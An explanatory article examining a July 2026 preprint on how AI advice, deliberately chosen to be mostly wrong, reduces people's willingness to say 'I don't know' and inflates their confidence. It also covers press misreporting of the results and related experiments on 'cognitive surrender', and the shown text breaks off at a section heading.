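# The July 2026 report that AI may harm critical thinking by making people less willing to say "I don't know"

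## What the report was and what it set out to test

In July 2026 three researchers at French and Italian universities released *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a paper on whether people become less willing to say "I don't know" when an AI can supply an answer. They ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people difficult questions. Some could get advice from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while a baseline group worked without it. Everyone was free to leave a question unanswered. The AI's advice was usually wrong by design. Even so, people who had the advice rarely said "I don't know". In the most widely quoted comparison, such responses fell from 44% of answers to 3%.

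Chiara Marcoccia is at the École Normale Supérieure, Valerio Capraro is an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca, and Walter Quattrociocchi is a professor of data science at Sapienza University of Rome. Quattrociocchi had already taken a public position on the subject. An earlier study from his team compared how people and language models judge reliability, and Sapienza's account of it, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, warns that plausible wording creates an illusion of knowledge. According to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Understanding AI, without illusions*, he and the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli also presented an open letter to Italy's Chamber of Deputies calling for a realistic view of AI. This background doesn't taint the data, but it helps explain the paper's vocabulary, since the researchers also describe fluent wording as standing in for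 knowledge when they discuss their results.

The researchers posted the July study on the preprint server arXiv on 15 July 2026. A preprint is a paper made public before journal referees have examined it. Gábor Hajdú noted in PCWPlus' Hungarian news report of 22 July, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, that the study had yet to be peer reviewed, and no revised version or journal publication was known as of early December. The researchers preregistered four of the five experiments, filing their predictions and planned analysis in advance, and the other repeats the first almost exactly. Their data, code and instructions are online, so outsiders can already check much of the work.

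### From preprint to headline

The press covered the report within days. On 19 July, The Next Web published *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, in which Capraro called the ability to say "I don't know" a recognition of the limits of our own knowledge. The article linked the finding to "cognitive surrender", a term Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School coined earlier that year for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It also reported that Capraro was especially worried about children, who are growing up with these systems before they have learned to think critically.

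A day later that last phrase was in a TechRadar headline, "For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important", which continued "Report finds AI really might be harming our critical thinking skills". TechRadar credited the technology site The Register for the story. The July study's abstract does not contain the words "critical thinking". TechRadar said the questions required it, but they asked about things like the colour of a football kit in a film, which mainly tests memory of the film. If the experiments involved critical thinking at all, it was in deciding whether to believe the chatbot. TechRadar also described the 3% as a share of participants, but the researchers had counted answers. Each person faced six questions, and their score was the share they declined to answer.

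Other outlets went further. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* described a lower score on six film questions as a loss of intelligence, which nobody had measured. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* promised to show how AI "tricks our brains". In Romania, Dumitrescu's (2026) *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* described a dangerous effect that people do not even notice. In mid-September, Orfanidou (2026) was still asking in the Greek edition of HuffPost how hard it has become to admit ignorance (*Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI;*).

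The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the study in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence*, is labelled "AI incident" for "direct harm to human cognitive health", and a tag beside that reason reads "AI generated". OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models do the sorting. A news service supplies clusters of articles, a small model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as concerning an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model then writes the title and summary from three of the articles.

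The label is hard to defend under the OECD's definitions. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, such as injury to someone's health, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Participants in the July study got film trivia wrong in an online survey, and no one examined their health. The OECD also says that it does not verify the news articles and that listing an event is not an endorsement. The label therefore reflects how journalists wrote about the study and adds no evidence.

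### The ideas behind the question

Critical thinking can mean a skill, such as telling a good argument from a bad one or noticing what a statistic leaves out. Pattie Maes of MIT had this sense in mind when she spoke of "the ability to question and analyze information" in MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. It can also mean a disposition, the habit of using that skill. A shopper may be able to compare prices per kilo and still buy the big "value" pack without checking the label. TechRadar's headline implies damage to skills, but the argument in the July study is that people's willingness changes.

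To suspend judgment is to decline to answer because one does not know. A passer-by does this by telling a lost tourist "sorry, I'm not from here" instead of pointing confidently down the wrong street. People do not always reward such honesty. The Irish Times (2025) described how media trainers teach interviewees to avoid saying "I don't know" by acknowledging the question, moving to safer ground and delivering a prepared message. In the July study, the researchers counted an explicit "I don't know", a blank and random typing as suspending judgment, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

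Deciding whether to answer a question or leave it blank takes metacognition, which means judging one's own thinking, including whether one knows enough. A student makes such a judgment, sometimes wrongly, when she decides she has studied enough for an exam. Having an adviser makes the task harder, because people must then judge the adviser's knowledge as well as their own. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports two experiments in which people planned events and could draw on an AI's suggestions. It starts from the premise that how much such a tool helps depends on whether its users can assess both its accuracy and their own expertise.

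Confidence is how sure a person says they are of an answer, which the July study measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely that figure matches how often the person is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives each of her guesses a 10% chance of being right, and gets one in ten right, is perfectly calibrated. People who know more can also be worse calibrated. In a study discussed in Joelle Renstrom's commentary for WBUR (2026), people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident about their own performance but judged it less accurately.

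Whether people answer also depends on their threshold for answering, which is how sure they must be before they give an answer instead of suspending judgment. Someone with a 20% hunch has reason to write it down at a pub quiz with no penalty for mistakes, but may sensibly leave the line blank in an exam that deducts marks for errors. People can therefore say "I don't know" less often either because they feel surer or because they require less certainty before answering, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

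Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot. Most people stopped memorising telephone numbers when their phones began to store them, and few would call this a failure of thinking. But Maes warned in the same MIT article that people who delegate their thinking will not get better at the kind of problem they delegate.

Over-reliance is a narrower charge, that someone follows advice more often than its quality warrants. A driver who obeys the satnav past a "road closed" sign is over-relying on it. People can also follow advice too rarely. Two weeks after the July study appeared, Capraro's university publicised research it had done with the University of Pavia. The title of the announcement, University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), ends with "we do not make as much use of it as we could". This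 does not really contradict the charge of over-reliance, because judging over-reliance requires knowing how good the advice was as well as how often people followed it.

### Why the advice had to be wrong

If Marcoccia and colleagues had offered people a reliable AI and counted how often they said "I don't know", they would have seen the same drop whether people had weighed the advice sensibly or had stopped asking themselves whether they knew. For example, a woman who does not know what colour the team wears in the football comedy *Bend It Like Beckham* will say so if left alone. If she can ask a friend who watched the film last night, she will answer "red and white" instead. There is nothing wrong with that, because she is now better informed.

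The researchers set out to separate the use of AI from its accuracy. They wrote six questions about small visual details in films that most people would find hard and that were likely to make the AI hallucinate, or invent an answer. From the second experiment on, they showed participants AI answers saved from the first, three for each question. The kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* is white and red, but in the saved answers it was blue, yellow with black trim, or white with dark blue trim. In the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*, the character Asenath has a cat, but in the saved answers it was a monkey, a falcon or a dove. The invented answers were fluent and included supporting detail, such as that the monkey was a female capuchin kept as a companion.

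With advice like this, a person who switches from "I don't know" to the AI's answer usually ends up with a wrong answer. A few of the saved answers were correct, though. For a question about the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, one of the three saved answers was "green", which the researchers accepted.

TechRadar reported that the researchers had purposely used a model with a lower accuracy rate. The researchers say they chose StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash because it was easy to build into their survey software, and that they selected the questions, not the model, for their tendency to produce errors. They never showed participants the model's name and saw no reason to think that the choice of model affected how people behaved. The choice did affect how accurate the advice was. The paper's supplement reproduces answers that ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to the same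 questions in July 2026, and all three answered the football kit and cat questions correctly.

The researchers first predicted that people who could consult the AI would suspend judgment less often than the baseline group. In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for suspending judgment. The researchers expected these incentives to make people without AI more willing to say "I don't know", and to have a weaker effect where AI advice was available.

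Using advice that is usually wrong can rule out one innocent explanation, that people said "I don't know" less often because they had come to know more. But the wrong answers don't establish what people had reason to expect of the AI before they read them. The researchers list a related limitation of the July study, which is that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

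## The five experiments and their results

All five experiments used the same six questions. Besides the questions about the football kit, the cat and the turtle, participants had to say which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, how Agatha wears her hair in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Even people who enjoyed these films would struggle to remember most of these details. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for small payments. From the second experiment on, they accepted only people based in the United States, few of whom are likely to have seen the Italian comedy.

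The basic payment was 30 pence. The researchers randomly assigned people either to a baseline group, who worked alone, or to a group with access to AI advice. The groups should therefore differ only by chance and in their access to the AI, and a statistical test can estimate how big a gap chance alone might produce. If people had chosen their own group, a gap might only mean that people who like chatbots also like guessing. People who had access to the AI but never asked it anything still counted towards their group's average, so most of the experiments measured the effect of having access to an AI, which isn't quite the same as the effect of reading its answer.

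The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes as an open model with 11 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to work out each piece of text. It did very badly on questions about these films. For Monica's vehicle, the saved answers were a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a Fiat 600, and one answer also named the wrong actress for the part.

Participants typed their answers freely, and two of the researchers coded almost 19,000 responses by hand. They agreed beforehand on what would count as suspending judgment, and their verdicts matched nearly every time. The few disagreements came from slips by one of them, which they settled by discussion. They had also planned to check their coding with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the idea because both models were unreliable at the task. The researchers don't mention hiding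 from the coders which group a response came from. Knowing the group would hardly affect how a coder told "idk" from "blue", but it could affect accuracy judgments a little more, because the coders also accepted some incomplete answers, such as "white" for a white and red kit.

### Studies 1a and 1b: access to advice

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and those with access to the AI could send each question to the live model. The survey software added an instruction to answer briefly and displayed the reply. These participants then typed their own response, in which they could copy the AI, contradict it or decline to answer.

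The baseline group suspended judgment on 36% of the questions and the AI group on 6%. This gap is 8.3 times its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would typically vary from sample to sample. A ratio of about 2 is usually enough to rule out chance. If access to the AI made no difference, a drop this large would occur less than once in 100 trillion experiments.

The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, perhaps because it was overloaded. This seems unlikely to have produced the result, since people whose requests failed were in much the same position as the baseline group and would presumably have said "I don't know" more often than those who got a response. The researchers repeated the experiment anyway.

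In Study 1b, with 310 new participants, the researchers replaced the live model with the saved answers, picking one at random for anyone who asked, so nobody had to wait or got an error. The baseline group, working alone, suspended judgment on 44% of the questions, an average of 2.6 out of six per person. The AI group did so on 3%, or about one "I don't know" for every six people. This was the only experiment the researchers did not preregister.

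The baseline groups in these two experiments followed the same procedure, yet one suspended judgment 8 percentage points more often than the other. Some of that difference is due to chance. The researchers also first mention restricting participation to people in the United States in Study 1b, so the two groups may have come from different populations. Across the five experiments, people with neither AI nor stakes suspended judgment 17% to 44% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for people with AI. The size of the drop therefore depended mostly on the baseline rate.

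Wrong answers carried no penalty in Studies 1a and 1b, so people had no practical reason to hold back if they had even a faint hunch or an AI's suggestion on the screen. The researchers saw this weakness and added stakes to the remaining experiments.

### Study 2: stakes and confidence

Study 2 had 812 participants in four groups. Two groups could ask for AI advice and two could not. In one group of each pair, participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These payments rewarded accuracy, although TechRadar described them as incentives "to be more honest". An honest "I don't know" earned nothing but avoided a possible loss.

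How sure should someone be before answering under this rule? If *p* is the chance of being right, an answer is worth on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents.

Answering earns money on average only when *p* is above one half. A person who is 30% sure loses 4 cents on average by answering, and one who is 70% sure gains 4 cents. Anyone who cares only about the money should therefore decline to answer whenever they think they are more likely to be wrong than right. Without stakes, the same person might as well guess. So there was good reason to expect the payments to make people say "I don't know" more often.

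Stakes barely increased how often people suspended judgment. Among people without AI, the rate rose from 17% without stakes to 21% with them, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Among people with the AI, it rose from 1% to 2%. Access to the AI made a much larger difference, lowering the rate by 16 percentage points without stakes and 19 points with them.

Study 2 was also the only experiment that asked participants after each question, "How confident are you about your answer?", on a scale from 0 to 100. Without stakes, average confidence was 30 in the baseline group and 76 among people with the AI, while accuracy was 28% and 10% respectively. On average, people working alone were therefore about as confident as their accuracy justified, while people with the AI were far too confident.

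Participants rated their confidence after every question, apparently including those they had declined to answer, and it is hard to know what a confidence of 20 in "I don't know" means. The researchers do not report separate averages for actual answers. But the ratings for declined questions can't explain much of the gap. Even if everyone in the baseline group who suspended judgment put their confidence at zero, the group's average for the questions they did answer would be about 36, still less than half the figure for people with the AI.

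Among people without AI, stakes raised confidence from 30 to 38, though the threat of losing money might be expected to make people more cautious. Accuracy in that group also rose, from 28% to 33%, so perhaps people tried harder or looked some answers up. The researchers did not record whether participants used other sources. Among people with AI, confidence was 76 without stakes and 74 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

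The researchers found two weaknesses in Study 2. They had explained the payment rule only once, at the start, and people may have forgotten it. The baseline group also said "I don't know" much less often than in the earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged people to guess. This is plausible, because people would find it awkward to rate their confidence in an answer they hadn't given.

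### Studies 3 and 4: reminders and unrequested advice

For Study 3, the researchers recruited 843 people, dropped the confidence ratings and displayed the payment rule beside every question in the groups with stakes. People without AI or stakes suspended judgment on 32% of questions, almost twice the rate in Study 2. The payment reminders can't explain the increase, because this group had no payment rule. Dropping the confidence ratings is the most likely explanation, although the two experiments used different people and the researchers never compared the procedures directly.

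This time, stakes did make people more willing to say "I don't know". The rate rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it, and both increases were statistically significant. But the AI again had a much larger effect than the money. People who had the AI and faced a penalty for every mistake still said "I don't know" much less often than people who had neither the AI nor a penalty.

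Suspending judgment carried no penalty under the payment rule, so people who saw the six reminders of the rule were presumably also reminded that they could decline to answer. People without stakes saw no such message, so some of the increase may be due to this hint and not to the money. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that was reminded it could decline but had no money at stake.

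In Studies 1a to 3, participants chose whether to ask the AI. People often don't have that choice outside the laboratory, because search engines put AI summaries above their results and writing assistants offer suggestions nobody requested. Study 4, with 853 participants, therefore repeated Study 3 but automatically displayed one of the saved answers beside each question. Without stakes, suspending judgment fell from 35% in the baseline group to 1% among people who saw the advice. With stakes, it fell from 39% to 7%.

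These results are very close to those of Study 3, which is not very surprising, because people in Study 3 who could choose to see advice and had no money at stake asked for it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. Study 4 also shows that people say "I don't know" less often even when the answer appears without their asking for it.

The table gives the averages for every group. The researchers did not score accuracy in Studies 1a and 1b.

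| Study | Stakes | Suspending judgment, no AI | Suspending judgment, AI | Accuracy, no AI | Accuracy, AI | Confidence, no AI | Confidence, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – | – | – |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% | – | – |
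| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% | – | – |
| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% | – | – |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% | – | – |

### What people did differently when money was at stake

People asked the AI for advice less often when mistakes cost them money. The average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Accuracy among people with the AI also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in all three experiments with stakes, doubling from 7% to 14% in Study 4. The AI's saved answers were the same with and without stakes, so better advice can't explain the higher accuracy.

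The researchers suggest that people did better because they relied on the AI less, and the sizes of the changes fit this. In Study 2, stakes reduced requests to the AI by about 8 per 100 questions. Wrong answers fell by a similar amount, and right answers replaced nearly all of them. In Study 3, requests and wrong answers each fell by about 12 per 100 questions, but right answers and "I don't know" replaced the wrong answers in almost equal numbers. These are group averages, so they don't prove that people answered correctly on the questions where they stopped asking the AI.

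But stakes also improved accuracy in Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice, so asking less often can't be the whole explanation. Some people must have seen the AI's answer and rejected it because they remembered the film, found the answer implausible or checked it elsewhere.

Participants could win or lose at most 60 cents, a small sum but not a trivial one next to their payment of 30 pence. The averages imply that participants with the AI lost between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those without it. (The researchers do not report the actual payouts. This calculation treats every answer that was neither right nor a suspension as wrong.) Anyone who had typed "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing. So the average participant answered too readily even without the AI, but the AI made this mistake much more expensive.

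The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether larger sums would have had a larger effect. They also mention reputation as a possible incentive. A lawyer who files a document citing an invented court case could damage their reputation, which is a greater loss than 10 cents.

### Why the main prediction failed

The main preregistered prediction for Studies 2, 3 and 4 was that stakes would do less to encourage "I don't know" when the AI was available, because the appeal of a fluent answer would outweigh the incentive to hold back. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, fertiliser and water interact if fertiliser helps a well-watered plant but does little for a dry one.

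Study 3 shows how the calculation works. Stakes raised suspending judgment by 8.9 percentage points among people without AI and by 6.2 points among people with it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which comes to −2.8 points once rounding is taken out. The researchers estimated it with a regression, a formula fitted to the data, in which "AI" and "stakes" each equal 1 if present and 0 if absent:

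suspending judgment (%) = 31.7 − 30.0 × AI + 8.9 × stakes − 2.8 × AI × stakes

For someone with neither AI nor stakes, the formula gives 31.7%. For someone with both, it gives 31.7 − 30.0 + 8.9 − 2.8 = 7.8%, as in the table. The last term, −2.8, would have been −8.9 if the AI had completely cancelled the effect of stakes, and zero if it had made no difference to that effect.

The interaction estimates were −3.4 points in Study 2, −2.8 in Study 3 and +1.2 in Study 4. None differs reliably from zero. The *p*-values were .312, .506 and .784, and researchers usually want less than .05 before they claim an effect. A *p*-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there is really no interaction. So the prediction failed in all three studies, and in Study 4 the estimate was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

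One reason is that stakes had little effect for the AI to blunt. The prediction assumed that stakes would clearly increase "I don't know" among people without AI, which the researchers had preregistered as a second prediction. But the increases were only 4, 9 and 5 points, and in the direct comparisons only the 9-point rise in Study 3 was statistically reliable. The other reason is that people with the AI did respond to the money at stake in Studies 3 and 4, by about 6 points each time.

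Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI and the stakes "acted largely independently". The estimates fit that description, but the data can't establish it, because failing to find an interaction doesn't show that there is none. A rough average of the three interaction estimates, weighted toward the more precise ones, is about −2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The effect of stakes on people without AI, averaged in the same way, was only between 5 and 6 points. So the true interaction could be zero or large enough to cancel most of the effect of stakes.

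The answer also depends on how one measures the effect. In Study 3, stakes had slightly less effect with the AI than without it in percentage points, but far more in proportional terms. "I don't know" became more than four times as common with the AI, but only a little over a quarter more common without it. In Study 4, it became almost six times as common with the AI and about a seventh more common without it. Percentage points measure how many more answers people withheld, and ratios measure how much the habit changed relative to where it started. Both are valid, but the proportional figures point away from the prediction.

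The researchers did find interactions elsewhere. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes raised accuracy among people with the AI but not among people without it, and the difference was statistically reliable in both (*p* = .026 and .011). A plausible explanation is that people who had been copying wrong answers could improve by copying fewer of them, whereas people who had never seen the film and had no AI could not improve much by trying harder. In Study 2, stakes helped both groups, and the researchers found no such interaction for accuracy, though they found one for confidence. All these analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers did not commit to them in advance. The results therefore deserve less trust than a successful prediction would, although the accuracy result appeared in two separate experiments.

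The preprint contains a few minor errors, none of which changes the conclusions. It gives the *p*-value for the main interaction in Study 2 as .312 in one place and .274 in another; only .312 fits the estimate. One sentence about Study 4 states that stakes improve accuracy when AI advice is "unavailable", which is the opposite of the result. Some tables also list more participants than the researchers say they analysed, perhaps because the counts include people who took part twice and were later removed.

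### Where the headline figures came from

The three results reported around the world in July came from different sets of participants. Willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The Next Web listed these results one after another, as if the same people had produced all three. The machine-written entry in the OECD monitor did the same, though it gave figures only for the first two and said that confidence "more than doubled".

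The fall from 44% to 3%, the largest in any of the five experiments, comes from Study 1b, in which the researchers scored neither accuracy nor confidence. In Study 1a, which was preregistered and had almost the same design, the fall was from 36% to 6%.

When nothing was at stake, people got 27.5% of answers right without AI and 9.2% with it. These figures pool Studies 2, 3 and 4, which is fair because the three experiments gave similar results. The drop in accuracy was smaller when there were stakes. People with AI were then right a little more than half as often as people without it, rather than a third as often.

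The confidence figures come from Study 2 alone, again from the groups without stakes. They are ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, not percentages of people. Study 2's baseline group suspended judgment on 17% of questions, less than half the 44% that the press reported alongside the confidence figures.

The popular phrase "twice as confident" fits the Study 2 groups with stakes, where confidence rose from 38 to 74 and accuracy fell by half. In the groups without stakes, confidence rose about two and a half times, from 30 to 76, and accuracy fell to roughly a third. The researchers use the two-and-a-half-times figure in their discussion, but their abstract mixes the two sets of results, saying that confidence "nearly doubled" while accuracy fell to a third. Capraro combined them in the same way when speaking to the press.

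The Next Web also reported that willingness to admit ignorance rose "from 3% to 8%" with financial incentives. The 3% is from Study 1b, which had no incentives, and the 8% is from Study 3, where the rate without stakes was 2%. The article also compared the 8% with the 44% baseline from Study 1b. The right comparison is with people in Study 3 who had the same stakes but no AI, and who suspended judgment on 41% of questions. The gap is similar either way.

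Only Study 2 provides all three results from the same people. When there were no stakes, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1%, reduced accuracy from 28% to 10%, and raised confidence from 30 to 76.

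## The authors' case that AI changes when people answer

Marcoccia and colleagues explain these results as a change in how people decide whether to answer at all. Studies of AI advice usually examine whether it makes answers better or worse. But people who have thought of an answer must also judge whether it is good enough to give, and the researchers believe that AI lowers the standard they use.

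### How a fluent answer could lower the threshold

A man answering the question about Asenath's pet on his own searches his memory, finds nothing and writes "I don't know". If a chatbot has already answered that the pet was a capuchin monkey, in a full sentence with a supporting detail, he considers whether that sounds right instead of what he remembers. The answer sounds right because language models learn to produce text that does, so he writes "monkey" and feels fairly sure of a wrong answer.

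In the researchers' terms, the fluent answer has lowered his threshold for answering. They think this could explain why people with the AI suspended judgment less often, felt more confident and made more mistakes, though a lower threshold would not by itself make anyone more confident. They offer this as "one interpretation" that fits their data, and in the abstract they write only that AI "may" alter the threshold.

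They also expect this of AI in particular because people can notice that they are unsure and hold back from answering, whereas a language model has to produce some output whatever the question. Someone who leaves a question to the model may therefore adopt both its answer and its failure to suspend judgment. A friend who hadn't seen the film would have said so, and the man would still have had no answer.

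Two of the researchers had made the point about language models more forcefully a few months earlier in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), which argued that models lack metacognition entirely and that a model's "I'm not sure" reflects no inner measure of doubt. Even if that is true, a model can still output "I don't know", and a person who reads it has no answer to adopt. The argument about inheritance requires only that chatbots answer nearly every time, and that behavior is specific to particular models and could change.

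The researchers extend their argument to people who did have an answer in mind. They cite work by the psychologist Asher Koriat suggesting that people usually become less sure when they meet a conflicting view, which should make them less inclined to answer. Wrong advice must often have conflicted with what participants would have written, yet their confidence went up. The researchers suspect that the AI's fluent answer led people to stop deliberating early, when they should have weighed it against their own view. That is plausible, but the researchers never asked participants for their own answers before showing them the AI's, so nobody knows how often the two conflicted.

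### What the researchers mean by "epistemia"

Marcoccia and colleagues connect this to "epistemia", a term Quattrociocchi's team introduced in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. That paper compared how six language models, experts and ordinary people rated news outlets. The models often matched the experts, but the researchers suspected that the models relied on associations between words rather than any standard of reliability.

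The meaning of "epistemia" has since shifted. Quattrociocchi and colleagues defined it as a "structural condition", "not a psychological quirk". On their account, it arises wherever people rely on systems that produce convincing text without any means of testing whether it is true, even when the text is accurate. A student who copies the correct date of a battle from a chatbot without checking it is in the same condition as one who copies the wrong date. The July study instead uses the word for users' tendency to accept an AI's output because it reads well. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) treats epistemia as one result of a wider cultural condition, in which people have come to expect information to be immediate and effortless, and rejects the idea that credulous individuals are the whole problem.

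Researchers can measure how strong a tendency is, but counting "I don't know" answers can't confirm a condition that holds whether or not the AI is right. The July study captures even the tendency only partly, because the researchers did not record whether participants checked the AI's answers elsewhere. "Epistemia" is therefore a name for their interpretation, and the evidence for it has to come from what participants did.

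### Willingness, not capacity

The researchers' most important qualification is that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". They infer this from what happened when participants stood to lose 10 cents for each mistake. Those with the AI consulted it less and got more answers right, and in two of the three experiments they also said "I don't know" more often. If they had lost the ability to judge what they knew, a 10-cent penalty could not have restored it.

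Marcoccia and colleagues cite a parallel finding about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to account for their accuracy. On this view, carelessness with an AI is partly a response to circumstances, which employers or schools could change.

The researchers list "critical thinking" among the preprint's keywords, but nothing in their argument implies that anyone's thinking skills got worse. They couldn't have detected a decline, since participants answered six questions in one sitting and never took an unaided test afterwards.

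The evidence that AI leaves people's capacity to say "I don't know" intact is also limited. Even with money at stake, people with the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. The researchers take the remaining gap as a sign of how strongly people are drawn to defer to the AI. But some participants may have tried hard to judge the advice and failed, because nothing about a falcon or a monkey showed that the advice was wrong. The experiments show that people kept some of their capacity to hold back, but not how much of it they could use with a wrong answer on the screen.

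### Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender

The closest earlier evidence comes from the Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) start from the distinction Daniel Kahneman popularized between fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They add a System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI. System 3 replaces the other two in cognitive surrender but only assists them in cognitive offloading. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave illustrates offloading with a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

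They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. This is a set of short puzzles in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then

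*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05

and the ball costs 5 cents. Many people have met this puzzle before, so Shaw and Nave used reworded problems of the same kind.

Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. When instructed to be wrong, it would have answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could then type any answer they liked.

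In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, a third of them without the chatbot. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71% of the problems it would answer correctly and 32% of those it would answer incorrectly. These figures include problems on which they didn't consult it. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

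The 80% figure overstates how common surrender was. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, presumably often by giving those same answers. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents did not give up a better idea when the chatbot gave the same answer. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm. Accuracy also rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be sensible when a system is more reliable than its user.

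The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving about half of them 30 seconds for each problem and the rest no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly chosen problem, which served as a baseline. On that problem, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71% of problems when it was right but only 12% when it was wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot could therefore more than make up for the lack of time, but wrong ones left people much worse off than guessing from intuition. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

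The authors recruited 450 people for the third experiment. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% among people without incentives or feedback, and followed right advice slightly more often. The table gives the figures for all three experiments. Its last two columns count only problems on which people consulted the chatbot.

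| Experiment and condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or incentives | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Even with incentives and feedback, people solved only 46% of problems when the chatbot was set up to be wrong, compared with 64% without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave always combined incentives with feedback, so they can't tell which did more. Feedback may have mattered a lot, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. In the July study, where participants had money at stake but got no feedback, accuracy with the AI rose by about 7 points at most. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, it rose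 by 15 points on problems where the chatbot was wrong. But the payments and questions also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Across the three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classified as cognitive surrender. In another 20% of cases, people rejected its answer and solved the problem, and in the remaining 7% they rejected it but still got the problem wrong. The classification depends only on the final answer, so a person who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like a person who copied the answer without reading further.

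### What counting "I don't know" added

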